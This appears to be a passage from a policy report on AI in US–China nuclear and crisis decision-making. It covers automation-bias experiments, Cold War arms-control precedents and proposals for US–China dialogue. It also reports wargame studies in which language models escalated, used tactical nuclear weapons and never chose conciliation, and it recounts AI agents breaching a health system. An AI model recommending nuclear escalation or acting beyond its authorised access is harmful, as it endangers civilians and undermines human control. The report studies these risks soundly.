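Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. They switched most often on the human analyst's advice when the adviser was well tested, but more often on the AI's advice when the adviser was still in testing.

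Deference to the AI rose and then fell as participants' knowledge of AI increased. Horowitz and Kahn scored each participant's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. They estimate that people with the lowest scores switched on an AI's advice 20 per cent of the time, those in the middle 25 per cent, and those with the highest scores 16 per cent. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The estimate for the most knowledgeable is uncertain, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. If the pattern is real, it is a concern, because most political leaders have probably heard a good deal about AI without learning how it fails.

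The switching rate measures influence rather than error, since people should change a wrong answer when the advice is right. Participants also had good reason to listen, because they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, hardly better than chance. When the advice contradicted them, they probably gave way much more than 23 per cent of the time, because the advice must often have agreed with their first answer and left them nothing to change.

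### The same test at West Point

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look at the aircraft was enough to check the advice, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of rounds and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4 and 45.1 per cent of rounds.

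The paper describes these percentages as covering rounds in which the advice contradicted the first answer. But the totals behind them, 516 rounds for the cadets and 1,592 for the public, are almost exactly the totals expected if they included every easier round with AI advice. In that case, many of the "rejections" came from people who were already right and kept their answer, and the figure of about 45 per cent greatly exaggerates how often people refuse good advice. In a separate statistical model that uses only the rounds with wrong advice, cadets followed that advice an estimated 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent. These estimates are a better guide to how people respond to a machine's mistakes.

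Kahn and colleagues think that military training and education about AI may explain the cadets' advantage, but accept that they cannot prove it. The cadets also got 77 per cent of their practice answers correct, against 52 per cent for the public, so they had more reason to trust their own judgement. The statistical model adjusts for this difference in accuracy, but it cannot fully adjust for the date, because the public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, and people had much more experience of AI by 2025.

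The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser was well tested as when told it was still in testing, while the matched public hardly distinguished between the two. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible if the description is accurate, but an officer who hears that a warning program has passed extensive tests will usually have to trust that claim without checking it.

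The cadets' results may not apply to serving officers, and are even less likely to apply to the generals who would brief a president. Earlier studies of American military samples, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found participants who trusted AI in theory but held conservative views about its proper use. Those views do not show what they would do when an AI was wrong. The Chinese participants in the first survey were urban civilians, so neither experiment shows how Chinese officers would behave.

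### How a warning centre differs

Several features of the test probably made it easier to resist bad advice than it would be in a nuclear warning centre.

Participants committed to an answer before they saw the recommendation. In a warning centre, the machine's alert usually comes first, because it tells the officers that there is something to judge. An officer who starts from the machine's conclusion has to find a reason to doubt it, whereas the participants already had a view of their own to defend.

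The figures for wrong advice also come only from rounds in which participants could check it. In the harder rounds, one of the three identifying features was completely hidden, so nobody could be sure of the answer by looking. A president can never check directly, because he cannot see the missiles and has to rely on officers who may themselves have only a single estimate from a program.

Another difference is that the test measured how people respond when a machine gives them wrong advice, but not whether they notice a problem when it gives them none. Kahn and colleagues list this as a limitation. It matters for the program discussed earlier that only filters warning data, because its most dangerous mistakes could be failures to pass on a signal.

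A very reliable program may also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. A good warning program might go years without a serious mistake, so officers would get very little practice overruling it.

The stakes of a nuclear decision may have the opposite effect, since Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that people become more cautious about trusting algorithms as decisions become more serious. Survey participants lost nothing by misidentifying a plane, whereas a president who launched on a false warning could kill millions of people and bring a real attack on his own country. He might demand far more evidence than any cadet did. These experiments cannot show whether his caution would outweigh the pressure of a ten-minute deadline, and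 nobody can ethically recreate that situation in a laboratory.

### Early simulations with language models

The harm from deferring to AI depends on the advice it gives. Since 2024, researchers have put large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in charge of imaginary countries to see what actions they take.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the training that makes models follow instructions and avoid harm. In each game, one model ran all eight countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade deals to nuclear attack. Each model played ten games in each of three scenarios, for a total of 150 games across the five models.

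The researchers scored every action for escalation, from −2 for a conciliatory step to 60 for a nuclear strike, with 28 for non-nuclear violence. GPT-3.5 escalated most. In the scenario that began with no conflict, its average score per country rose from about 10 to 26 over the game, and about 0.2 per cent of its actions were nuclear. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons in any scenario, while the version of GPT-4 without safety training did so in about 7 per cent of its actions. All five models escalated at the outset, and none showed a statistically significant move towards peace afterwards. However, most of the increases over a whole game were not significant either.

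Rivera and colleagues call this an "illustrative proof-of-concept" and warn that the results depend on how they described the countries and their aims, some of which conflicted from the start. They also had no human players to compare the models with.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) tested national security experts and language models in the same crisis simulation. The 214 experts, divided into 48 teams, advised a US president as an American carrier group faced a large number of Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the game separately, with 80 simulated games for each set-up. The study compared how often experts and models chose each of 21 actions, and did not use a single escalation score.

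GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o, so the newer models were not closer to human judgement. The results on aggression were mixed, although Payne, whose own study is described next, later summarised the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts. In the first move, all three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, however, were more willing than the experts to let a new AI weapon choose targets. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on the Chinese boats when the briefing included the president's three priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation, which suggests that clear instructions may not be enough to control a model.

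The models were also poor at imitating people. When told to simulate a team's discussion, they produced what Lamparth and colleagues call "a farcical harmony", and it made no significant difference whether the simulated team members were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. Such an adviser could make a leader wrongly think that several people had debated a question thoroughly.

Some of the human teams read that the AI weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not, but this had no detectable effect on their recommendations. With only 48 teams, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The result contrasts with the cadets' attention to testing and suggests that even people with national security experience do not always adjust their plans to a machine's reliability.

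### Frontier models in a nuclear crisis

The models in those two studies are now several generations old. Payne (2026), of King's College London, tested much more capable ones in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The tournament had 21 games and 329 turns. In each turn, both sides first announced what they meant to do and then chose an action, which did not have to match.

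The actions formed a ladder of 30 steps. Payne assigned each step a number, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for full nuclear war, but showed the models descriptions of the steps without the numbers. The table shows how often each model reached each of four steps.

| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
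| Use of tactical nuclear weapons (450 or more) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes (850 or more) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Full nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Full nuclear war was rare, occurring only three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action and the game raised it to the maximum, because Payne had built in random accidents that made some actions more severe than the player had chosen. The opponent could not tell an accident from a deliberate attack.

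The ladder had eight conciliatory steps, from a minor concession to surrender, but no model ever chose one, even when it was losing badly. The models' mildest action was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7 per cent of their choices.

The rules explain some of this. The side that acted more aggressively gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a big enough lead won the game. Using nuclear weapons against conventional forces brought an extra gain. Nuclear fighting destroyed forces on both sides, but the scoring as Payne describes it does not count dead civilians. A model that used nuclear weapons may therefore have been playing the game well rather than judging that a real country should use them. But an AI adviser in a real crisis would also pursue whatever goal its users gave it, and they might not mention everything that a human adviser would take for granted.

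The effect of deadlines matters most for a launch decision. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost every time, and the median of the highest step it took in each game was 175. In games with a fixed final turn, that median was 900, and the model used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won three-quarters of them. Payne suggests that safety training had raised the model's threshold for escalating without setting an absolute limit, though he cannot confirm this without access to OpenAI's training. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, which may account for some of the change.

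If the effect is real, officials could test a model in calm exercises, find it cautious, and get very different advice from it in an emergency. A country that might launch on warning would be seeking advice in the conditions where its tests were least informative. The comparison with a real emergency is loose, because the models had a limited number of turns rather than only minutes to decide.

Payne accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and he expected newer versions to replace these models soon, which has since happened. He writes that nobody proposes letting such models make nuclear decisions. His results show that capable models can recommend nuclear use under some instructions and rules, but not how often a system that a military had built, tested and restricted for warning officers would do so, or whether the United States or China has such a system.

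### What the person at the decision needs

None of these experiments gives a person a model's advice in a nuclear crisis. The surveys test how people respond to advice, but only on a question about aircraft, and the simulations put models in a crisis with nobody to advise. Connecting the two kinds of evidence therefore takes some guesswork. A more useful study would run something like the Taiwan Strait game with serving officers, give half the teams an AI adviser that is sometimes wrong, and see whether their decisions differ from those of the other teams.

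The experiments give a reason to value the Lima statement. The cadets resisted the machine's wrong advice more than nine times in ten, whereas an automatic launch system would have acted on it. If both countries keep a person in charge of the decision to use nuclear weapons, a faulty program cannot start a nuclear war by itself, however officers use their software.

For dangers other than automatic launch, the statement's value depends heavily on decision support. Suppose, for illustration, that three people must approve an attack and that each would follow a false warning 8 per cent of the time, like the cadets. If they judge independently, all three will be fooled about 5 times in 10,000. If they all look at the same screen and the second and third take their cue from the first, the figure could be close to 8 in 100. Both arrangements satisfy the Lima statement equally, but the risk could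 be more than a hundred times greater in the second.

Giving the officials separate sources of information would therefore probably help more than training one more of them to be sceptical. The broader American, British and French wording of 2022 does address this part of the problem, because it covers "informing" the decision, but it does not require independent checks either.

Some of the remedies would be easy to adopt. Officers could record their own reading of the sensors before they see the program's, as participants did in the aircraft test. Exercises could include false alarms that the program classifies as attacks and real attacks that it misses, so that people practise overruling it. Governments could test advisory models under deadlines as well as in calm conditions. Washington and Beijing could compare rules like these without revealing how their software works, so the rules would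 be a reasonable subject for the exchange of testing practices that Bessent said he expected.

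## What followed earlier small agreements between rivals

History gives some idea of what happens to modest agreements between hostile governments over ten or twenty years, which laboratory experiments cannot show. The United States made several such agreements with the Soviet Union during the Cold War and has made others with China since 1998. Five cases are similar enough to the steps of 2024 and 2026 to be worth comparing.

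### 1963: a hotline and a partial test ban

Washington and Moscow had each proposed better communication between their leaders before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought them close to nuclear war. They signed the hotline agreement the following June. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Hot Line Agreements*, each government had to keep its end of the line running continuously and deliver messages promptly to its leader. An annex settled the routes, the equipment and who paid for what. The line cost little and required neither side to reveal secrets. The United States used it during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war to stop Moscow misreading the movements of American warships, and it was used again in the 1973 war. The two governments agreed to modernise it in 1971, 1984 and 1988.

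The test ban followed in August 1963, after years of argument about inspection. Seismic instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit suspicious sites. Kennedy's officials thought eight to ten visits a year would deter cheating, and Kennedy would consider five or six. Khrushchev offered two or three. He later wrote that inspectors would have found his country "in a relatively weak position" (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). The negotiators removed the need for inspectors by leaving underground tests out of the treaty, and they finished in less than two weeks, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

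Under the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Radioactive fallout dropped sharply, but both countries kept developing weapons. Kimball and Boese (2003) write in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* that Kennedy won over his military chiefs by promising them an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. They add that the treaty reduced public pressure for a full ban by ending the most visible part of the arms race. A small agreement can delay a larger one in this way. Negotiators did not complete a full ban until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

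### 1972: rules for rival navies

In the 1960s American and Soviet ships bumped each other and staged mock attacks, and aircraft flew low over ships. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying close to an American aircraft carrier several times, killing the bomber's crew. The United States had proposed talks that March, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970. Naval officers then settled the Incidents at Sea agreement in two nine-day sessions, largely out of public view, according to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*.

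The agreement bans simulated attacks and requires ships to use standard signals. Each navy reports incidents through its attaché in the other's capital, and the two sides meet every year to review them. Each navy gave up some ways of harassing the other, though the agreement does not limit either navy's size or weapons. The Soviets also dropped their demand for fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft, which the Americans opposed, according to a U.S. Naval Institute article.

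The US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement had good results. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, puts the number of incidents at a hundred a year before the agreement and forty a year two years after it took effect. During the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident. John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at the annual meeting, "those practices stopped". The US Navy also changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained.

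The annual meeting also continued despite a breakdown in relations. In April 1980, four months after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, the US Navy complained of eight incidents involving one of its ships in the Barents Sea. The Navy's chief considered postponing the May meeting in Moscow. A legal adviser objected that postponing would let the Soviets claim the agreement had lapsed, and that the meeting existed to deal with violations. The delegation went but declined the more lavish entertainment, as Winkler (2022) recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*.

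Dangerous encounters still happen. Winkler's book on the subject lists more than 300 reportable incidents since 1972 between the US Navy and the Soviet, Russian or Chinese navies, according to a review by Bogart (2018). The agreement led in 1973 to a protocol protecting civilian ships, but never to limits on the navies. American and Russian officers still held the annual review in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

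### 1985: a sentence, and then a treaty

Ronald Reagan told Congress in 1984 that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. He and Mikhail Gorbachev put the sentence into a joint statement in Geneva in November 1985, as Ozimek notes. It required no concessions, and either side could breach it only by starting a nuclear war.

Two years later, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which abolished their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed about 2,700 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet, and inspected each other's sites for 13 years. The two countries also went on to cut their long-range weapons, and many arms controllers regard 1988 to 1998 as a "golden era", according to Edelman (2021), in *Arms Control*. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019 after accusing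 Russia of deploying a banned missile.

This is the most encouraging precedent for the Lima statement because a bare sentence came before a deep and verified agreement, though the sentence probably did little to bring the treaty about. Negotiations on these missiles had begun in 1981, broken down in late 1983 and resumed in March 1985, eight months before the two leaders met. Moscow badly wanted the American missiles out of West Germany, where they could reach Soviet territory within minutes, and Gorbachev accepted inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had refused. The 1985 statement also committed both sides to speed up the arms talks. The presidents in Lima had no negotiation on AI limits to speed up, and neither did the three leaders who repeated the 1985 sentence in Shenzhen.

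### Since 1998: calls that China did not take

In January 1998 the United States and China agreed to consult each other about military safety at sea. The agreement set up meetings but, unlike the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, did not include detailed rules of conduct, so it required very little of either side.

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, the damaged American plane landed on the island, and China held its crew for eleven days. American diplomats tried for hours to reach senior Chinese officials, who did not take their calls. The two sides did not hold a special meeting under the 1998 agreement until September.

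The United States and China set up a telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008, but it did not ensure that they would talk. Beijing suspended a military hotline in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The following February, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, and China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. The two governments agreed in November 2023 to reopen the hotline but have used it little since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, citing the South China Morning Post.

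The South Korean broadcaster SBS reported that the maritime meetings also lapsed after December 2021 and resumed only after Woodside. They have been regular since 2025. Global Times reports that at the November 2026 session in Shanghai, the two sides reviewed how they were following a set of rules for encounters at sea and in the air. Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* describes these later rules as voluntary and ambiguous.

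Pedrozo, who worked at the Pentagon while the 1998 agreement was being negotiated, offers the best explanation of why it achieved less than the 1972 one. The American and Soviet navies both wanted to sail freely around the world. China objects to American military surveillance in its exclusive economic zone, which extends 200 nautical miles from its coast, while Washington considers the surveillance lawful. Rules that made encounters between the two militaries safer would also make the surveillance safer, and China wants it to stop. China also used fishing boats, cargo ships and civilian patrol vessels for much of its harassment, and an agreement between navies would not cover them. Pedrozo opposed a 1972-style agreement with China, partly because he thought it would flatter a weaker navy. That argument is less convincing now that the Chinese fleet has grown, but the legal dispute remains.

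### 2015: a promise about hacking

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal intellectual property for economic advantage. Keeping the promise could have required China to give up a lot, since American officials believed that Chinese hackers were stealing technology on a large scale. The United States, which said it did not spy for its companies, gave up little.

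China also agreed under pressure. The United States had charged five Chinese officers with commercial hacking in May 2014, and about a week before Xi's visit, the press reported that Washington was preparing sanctions.

The best figures come from the security company FireEye, which tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) counts 262 successful break-ins from early 2013 to mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. FireEye saw more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

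Intrusions had been falling since mid-2014, and most of the drop came before the presidents met, so it is weak evidence that the agreement worked. FireEye attributes the decline to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of Chinese hacking, and American pressure, and treats the agreement as one event in a longer change. Thirteen of the groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement.

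The figures may also mislead. FireEye mostly sees what happens to its own customers, and a critic quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Are China's hackers shying away from US targets?* called the sample small. The Council on Foreign Relations' *US-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* warns that some hackers may have become harder to detect. In June 2016, a senior American official told reporters that the government was "still doing an assessment" of compliance, though follow-up talks with China had gone well (Fortune, 2016).

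No larger agreement followed. In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign against companies, and American officials said China had broken its promise. China denied the accusation.

### What the more successful cases had in common

The table lists four conditions that might explain why some agreements led to more than others. It lists the two 1963 agreements separately because their results differed.

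| Agreement | Recent shared scare | Means of checking | Matching interests | Same leaders for the next two years | What came after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Yes | Test messages | Yes | No | Use in crises; three upgrades |
| Test ban, 1963 | Yes | Each side's own sensors | Yes, on fallout | No | Lasting compliance; more underground tests |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Collisions and a crash | Crews saw what happened | Yes | Yes | Fewer incidents; annual reviews for decades |
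| Nuclear war sentence, 1985 | War fears of 1983 | None | Yes | Yes | Verified treaty in 1987 |
| Military consultation, 1998 | No | Crews saw what happened | No | Yes | Unanswered calls; suspensions |
| Hacking promise, 2015 | No | Victims and security firms | Partly, under pressure | No | Fewer intrusions, then charges of breach |

Shared interests seem to matter most. The agreements that both sides used or kept for decades aimed to prevent something neither wanted, such as a misunderstanding between leaders or a collision at sea. Verification also helps, but it does not require inspectors if each side can observe the other's conduct from outside.

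Small agreements between rivals can last without the same leaders in power. Kennedy was killed within months of signing the 1963 agreements and Khrushchev fell from power the next year, yet both agreements survived. Keeping the same leaders probably mattered more between 1985 and 1987, when Reagan and Gorbachev still had to negotiate a difficult treaty.

A handful of cases cannot show which of four possible causes was responsible. The cases are also not a fair sample, because people remember agreements that lasted and retired negotiators like to write about them, while near misses get less attention. In spring 1960, for example, the three nuclear powers had narrowed their differences on a treaty that would ban all but small underground tests and temporarily halt those. Then the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane, and the chance of an agreement disappeared.

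The clearest successes also concerned things that people could see or count. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere leaves traces that other countries can detect, and inspectors can watch a missile being cut up. The hacking promise is the case closest to AI, and its evidence is the hardest to interpret, even though victims may notice a break-in. A change to a program inside a warning centre has no victim who might notice it.

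### The missile crisis that China never had

McGuire thinks a shared scare matters most. He argues that American and Soviet nuclear talks produced nothing of substance until the Cuban missile crisis gave leaders and negotiators on both sides a visceral sense of responsibility for preventing catastrophe. Within about nine months, the two countries had agreed to the hotline and the test ban. He says Chinese leaders have no similar experience to draw on, which he thinks helps to explain China's distrust of arms control.

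Burr and Montford agree with McGuire that the dangers of the crisis increased both sides' interest in a test ban, but McGuire understates what came before. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing for nearly three years from late 1958, and Washington and Moscow both signed the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which bans nuclear explosions on that continent. The crisis also did not end the quarrel over inspections, which the negotiators avoided by choosing a narrower ban that Washington had been suggesting since 1959.

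Other scares set back efforts at restraint. The spy plane incident wrecked the 1960 negotiations, and the halt in nuclear testing collapsed during the Berlin crisis of 1961. The next year, nuclear powers conducted a record 178 tests. Fear led to restraint after the Cuban missile crisis partly because both leaders had found a way out together.

China had its own nuclear scare in 1969, when its troops fought Soviet troops on their shared border and Moscow hinted at attacking Chinese nuclear sites. When the Soviet premier tried to telephone Mao Zedong that March, the Chinese operator refused to connect him. Chinese leaders left Beijing that October because they feared an attack. The scare led to border talks and pushed China towards the United States, but it did not make Beijing enthusiastic about arms control.

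China also had reason to see the 1963 test ban as directed against it. Kennedy wanted the ban partly to stop or isolate the Chinese nuclear programme, and he told his negotiator to find out whether Moscow would consider joint action against it. Khrushchev did not take up the hint. The Chinese understood that the treaty was meant to isolate them, and they exploded their first bomb in October 1964. Washington sees the treaty as evidence that rivals can learn restraint from a crisis, but Beijing may see it as a case of two stronger powers using restraint to keep a weaker one down, and it makes a similar complaint about AI safety and chip controls today.

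### Whether 2026 has supplied one

McGuire calls waiting for an AI version of the Cuban Missile Crisis a gamble that risks disaster. Since he wrote, several AI incidents have prompted comparisons to that crisis.

The breaches by OpenAI agents are one candidate. According to Channel 4 News' *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* (2026), the agents broke into the Australian health system in June, but OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September because it had been slow to discover the breach. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called it "really terrifying" and thought the danger was greater between countries that have little trust in each other. But the known breaches did not hit China, and nobody appears to have mistaken them for an act of war.

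A more frightening candidate involved a Chinese ship. CNN reported in September that American forces had prepared to intercept it that spring, during the war with Iran, with aircraft and boarding troops ready. They were relying on an intelligence report that an analyst at a special operations headquarters in Hawaii had prepared with a chatbot. The analyst had asked the chatbot about the ship's cargo, and it combined public and secret material and reached a false conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to put the result into a standard report format that officers trust. Hürriyet's *Yapay zekâya kırmızı telefon* ("A red telephone for AI") says the report described parts linked to a nuclear weapons programme. Officials found the mistake shortly before the planned operation and called it off.

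One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". That is one person's judgement, and boarding a ship might have led to a furious protest but no fighting. Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026), summarising an opinion piece in The Guardian, describes the story as not independently verified. If the account is right, it is a real case of the danger discussed in the last section, in which people make the decision but rely on false information from a machine. The Lima statement would not have applied, because nobody was deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's rule about human involvement would have allowed the operation.

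The incident is still a poor substitute for the Cuban missile crisis. Chinese leaders may not have known about it until the press did, so the two governments did not share the experience. The American public does not seem to have been very alarmed either. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that the technology industry ignored it and focused on imaginary catastrophes.

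Smaller scares may produce smaller agreements. Worry about Mythos preceded the Beijing summit in May, and Washington proposed the incident channel a few days after the CNN report appeared. The report probably did not cause the proposal, which officials had likely prepared earlier. Still, the summer's incidents gave both governments a concrete reason to want a warning line, though not a reason to slow their own AI development. China also has some reason to be suspicious when American companies urge caution. Channel 4 News reports that many in China see talk of human extinction as self-serving and an attempt to hold their country back.

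### The closest relatives of Lima and the incident channel

The Lima statement most resembles the 1985 sentence in form, since both record something the leaders already believed and neither limits a weapon. In method it is more like the test ban, because negotiators reached both agreements by leaving out whatever would have needed inspectors. Unlike the Lima statement, though, the test ban stopped tests that the United States and the Soviet Union had been conducting. The United States and China have also not started a negotiation like the one that produced the 1987 treaty.

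The incident channel has the same purpose as the 1963 hotline, but military lines between the United States and China have failed when they were most needed. Beijing has tended to cut contact to show displeasure, so a line to China is most likely to fail during a dispute.

A channel for messages about runaway AI programs has one advantage over the 1998 arrangement. China gains little from making American surveillance near its coast safer, because it wants that surveillance to end. But neither government wants a runaway program to start a conflict, and China could answer a message about one without accepting any American claim. Interests align here about as well as they did over the hotline.

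The 1972 agreement may be the better model for running the channel. Washington argued in 1962 that a hotline should be kept for emergencies, which makes sense for a line between presidents. Technical staff would benefit from using their channel routinely, because they would get to know each other and notice an unanswered message sooner. An annual review of incidents would also help, if both governments were willing to hold it even when relations were bad, as the American navy did in 1980.

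The 1972 agreement makes no provision for a side that does not know what its own forces have done, because a navy knows where its ships are. The AI channel would need such a provision. In the Australian case, the company responsible did not know for weeks what its agents had done.

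## What studies of shared interests, surveys and experts conclude

Cold War precedents can only suggest what the United States and China might agree on about AI. Researchers have also looked for common ground directly, by comparing American and Chinese writing on AI and by asking what safety work rivals could do together without revealing secrets.

### What each country tells its own people

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents collected in April 2024. The set included regulations, technical standards, draft laws by Chinese scholars, and papers from companies such as Tencent and OpenAI. They left out international declarations to see how each country describes its priorities at home. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read the originals line by line and labelled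 430 passages by the AI risk or governance method each discussed. Two of them separately rated how much the countries overlapped on each subject, then settled disagreements by discussion.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users not knowing how a system works; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, academics and others |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; results nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; testing models; simulated attacks on them |
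| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on computing power and data; liability; pilot schemes |

The United States and China overlap most on the qualities any buyer would want in a product, and less on the dangers that would justify a more demanding agreement. Controls on computing power, which verified limits on AI development would probably need, are among the areas with less overlap.

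Even a moderate rating can hide a large difference. Both countries want companies to test their models, but in 2024 they were mostly testing for different things. American officials wanted to know whether a model would make it easier to build a biological weapon. A Chinese state think tank tested models on hazardous chemicals, but classified the subject as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. This gap may have narrowed since then. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a finding that risk tests at the Shanghai AI Laboratory have moved closer to American and British ones.

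The American half of the comparison is now dated. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from nine executive-branch documents, mainly Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this but expect some continuity, for example in export controls and technical standard-setting. They also caution that common ground does not show where talks would be most valuable.

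Their main recommendation has held up better. They wanted the two governments to discuss tests for capabilities that threaten national security and ways to keep advanced models from criminals and terrorists. The protocol Bessent proposed in May 2026 was about the second.

### Which safety work rivals could share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses four fields for the risk that technical cooperation could backfire. Cooperation might advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, or expose secrets from other sensitive fields. It might also let a partner do deliberate harm, for instance by planting a hidden flaw in shared software.

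| Field | Example | A main danger | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Confirming how much computing power a company used to train a model | Inspectors learn about the other side's hardware and security | Less difficult |
| Protocols | Agreeing what counts as an AI incident | A state steers the standard to favour its own companies | Less difficult |
| Shared infrastructure | A joint computing centre for safety research | A partner uses it to build harmful systems | More difficult |
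| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | The tests reveal secrets or ways to get more out of a model | More difficult |

Nobody has tested these reasoned judgements on a joint US–China project, and Bucknall and colleagues did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation. They also describe the Lima statement as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command systems, which overstates the precedent.

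Protocols are relatively safe because they mostly contain what both sides already know. A shared definition of an AI incident would also give the two governments much of what they need for their warning channel.

The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expected is more difficult. Testers have to draw out a model's best performance to find the worst it can do, and the techniques for doing this can also make the model more capable in ordinary use. Rivals could more safely compare tests for false or biased answers, or study whether existing tests are reliable. Siddiqui and colleagues wanted the governments to discuss other tests, which matter most for security but are also the riskiest to compare.

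Some AI safety methods might be simple enough to share. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The United States could explain these devices without revealing how its weapons worked, and it was safer if Soviet weapons had them too. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a reliable way to stop an AI system copying itself without permission might meet both conditions.

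More recent work mostly builds on these ideas. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, produced by a meeting of scientists from several countries, compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but share safety information. It names verification, risk-management standards and some risk evaluations as promising areas. However, it cites Bucknall and colleagues for this list, so it adds little independent support.

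*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a series of stages. The two countries would first share information and track AI chips, then set up secure lines between senior officials and give advance notice of large training runs. A formal agreement would follow much later. The incident channel would be one of the early steps. However, neither government has agreed to give notice of training runs, and the military consultations that began in 1998 show that an early step can fail to lead to further ones.

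### Advice from a weapons laboratory

Camp and Bachman (2025) wrote *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* for Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. They identified three obstacles to collaboration: commercial rivalry, disagreement over the UN's role, and different values. They thought different values might matter less under Trump, whose order on AI did not mention democracy or human rights.

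The first proposal from one group of experts was an official dialogue on military AI, with the Pentagon taking part. They reasoned that the talks should concentrate on armed forces because Trump did not want to burden American companies. China had declined to join an American-led declaration on military AI, but the Lima statement suggested that China might accept narrower points one at a time in private.

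The governments attached the 2026 dialogue to their trade talks, which was almost the opposite of what the report suggested. They did follow another of its suggestions by using a presidential summit to announce further talks.

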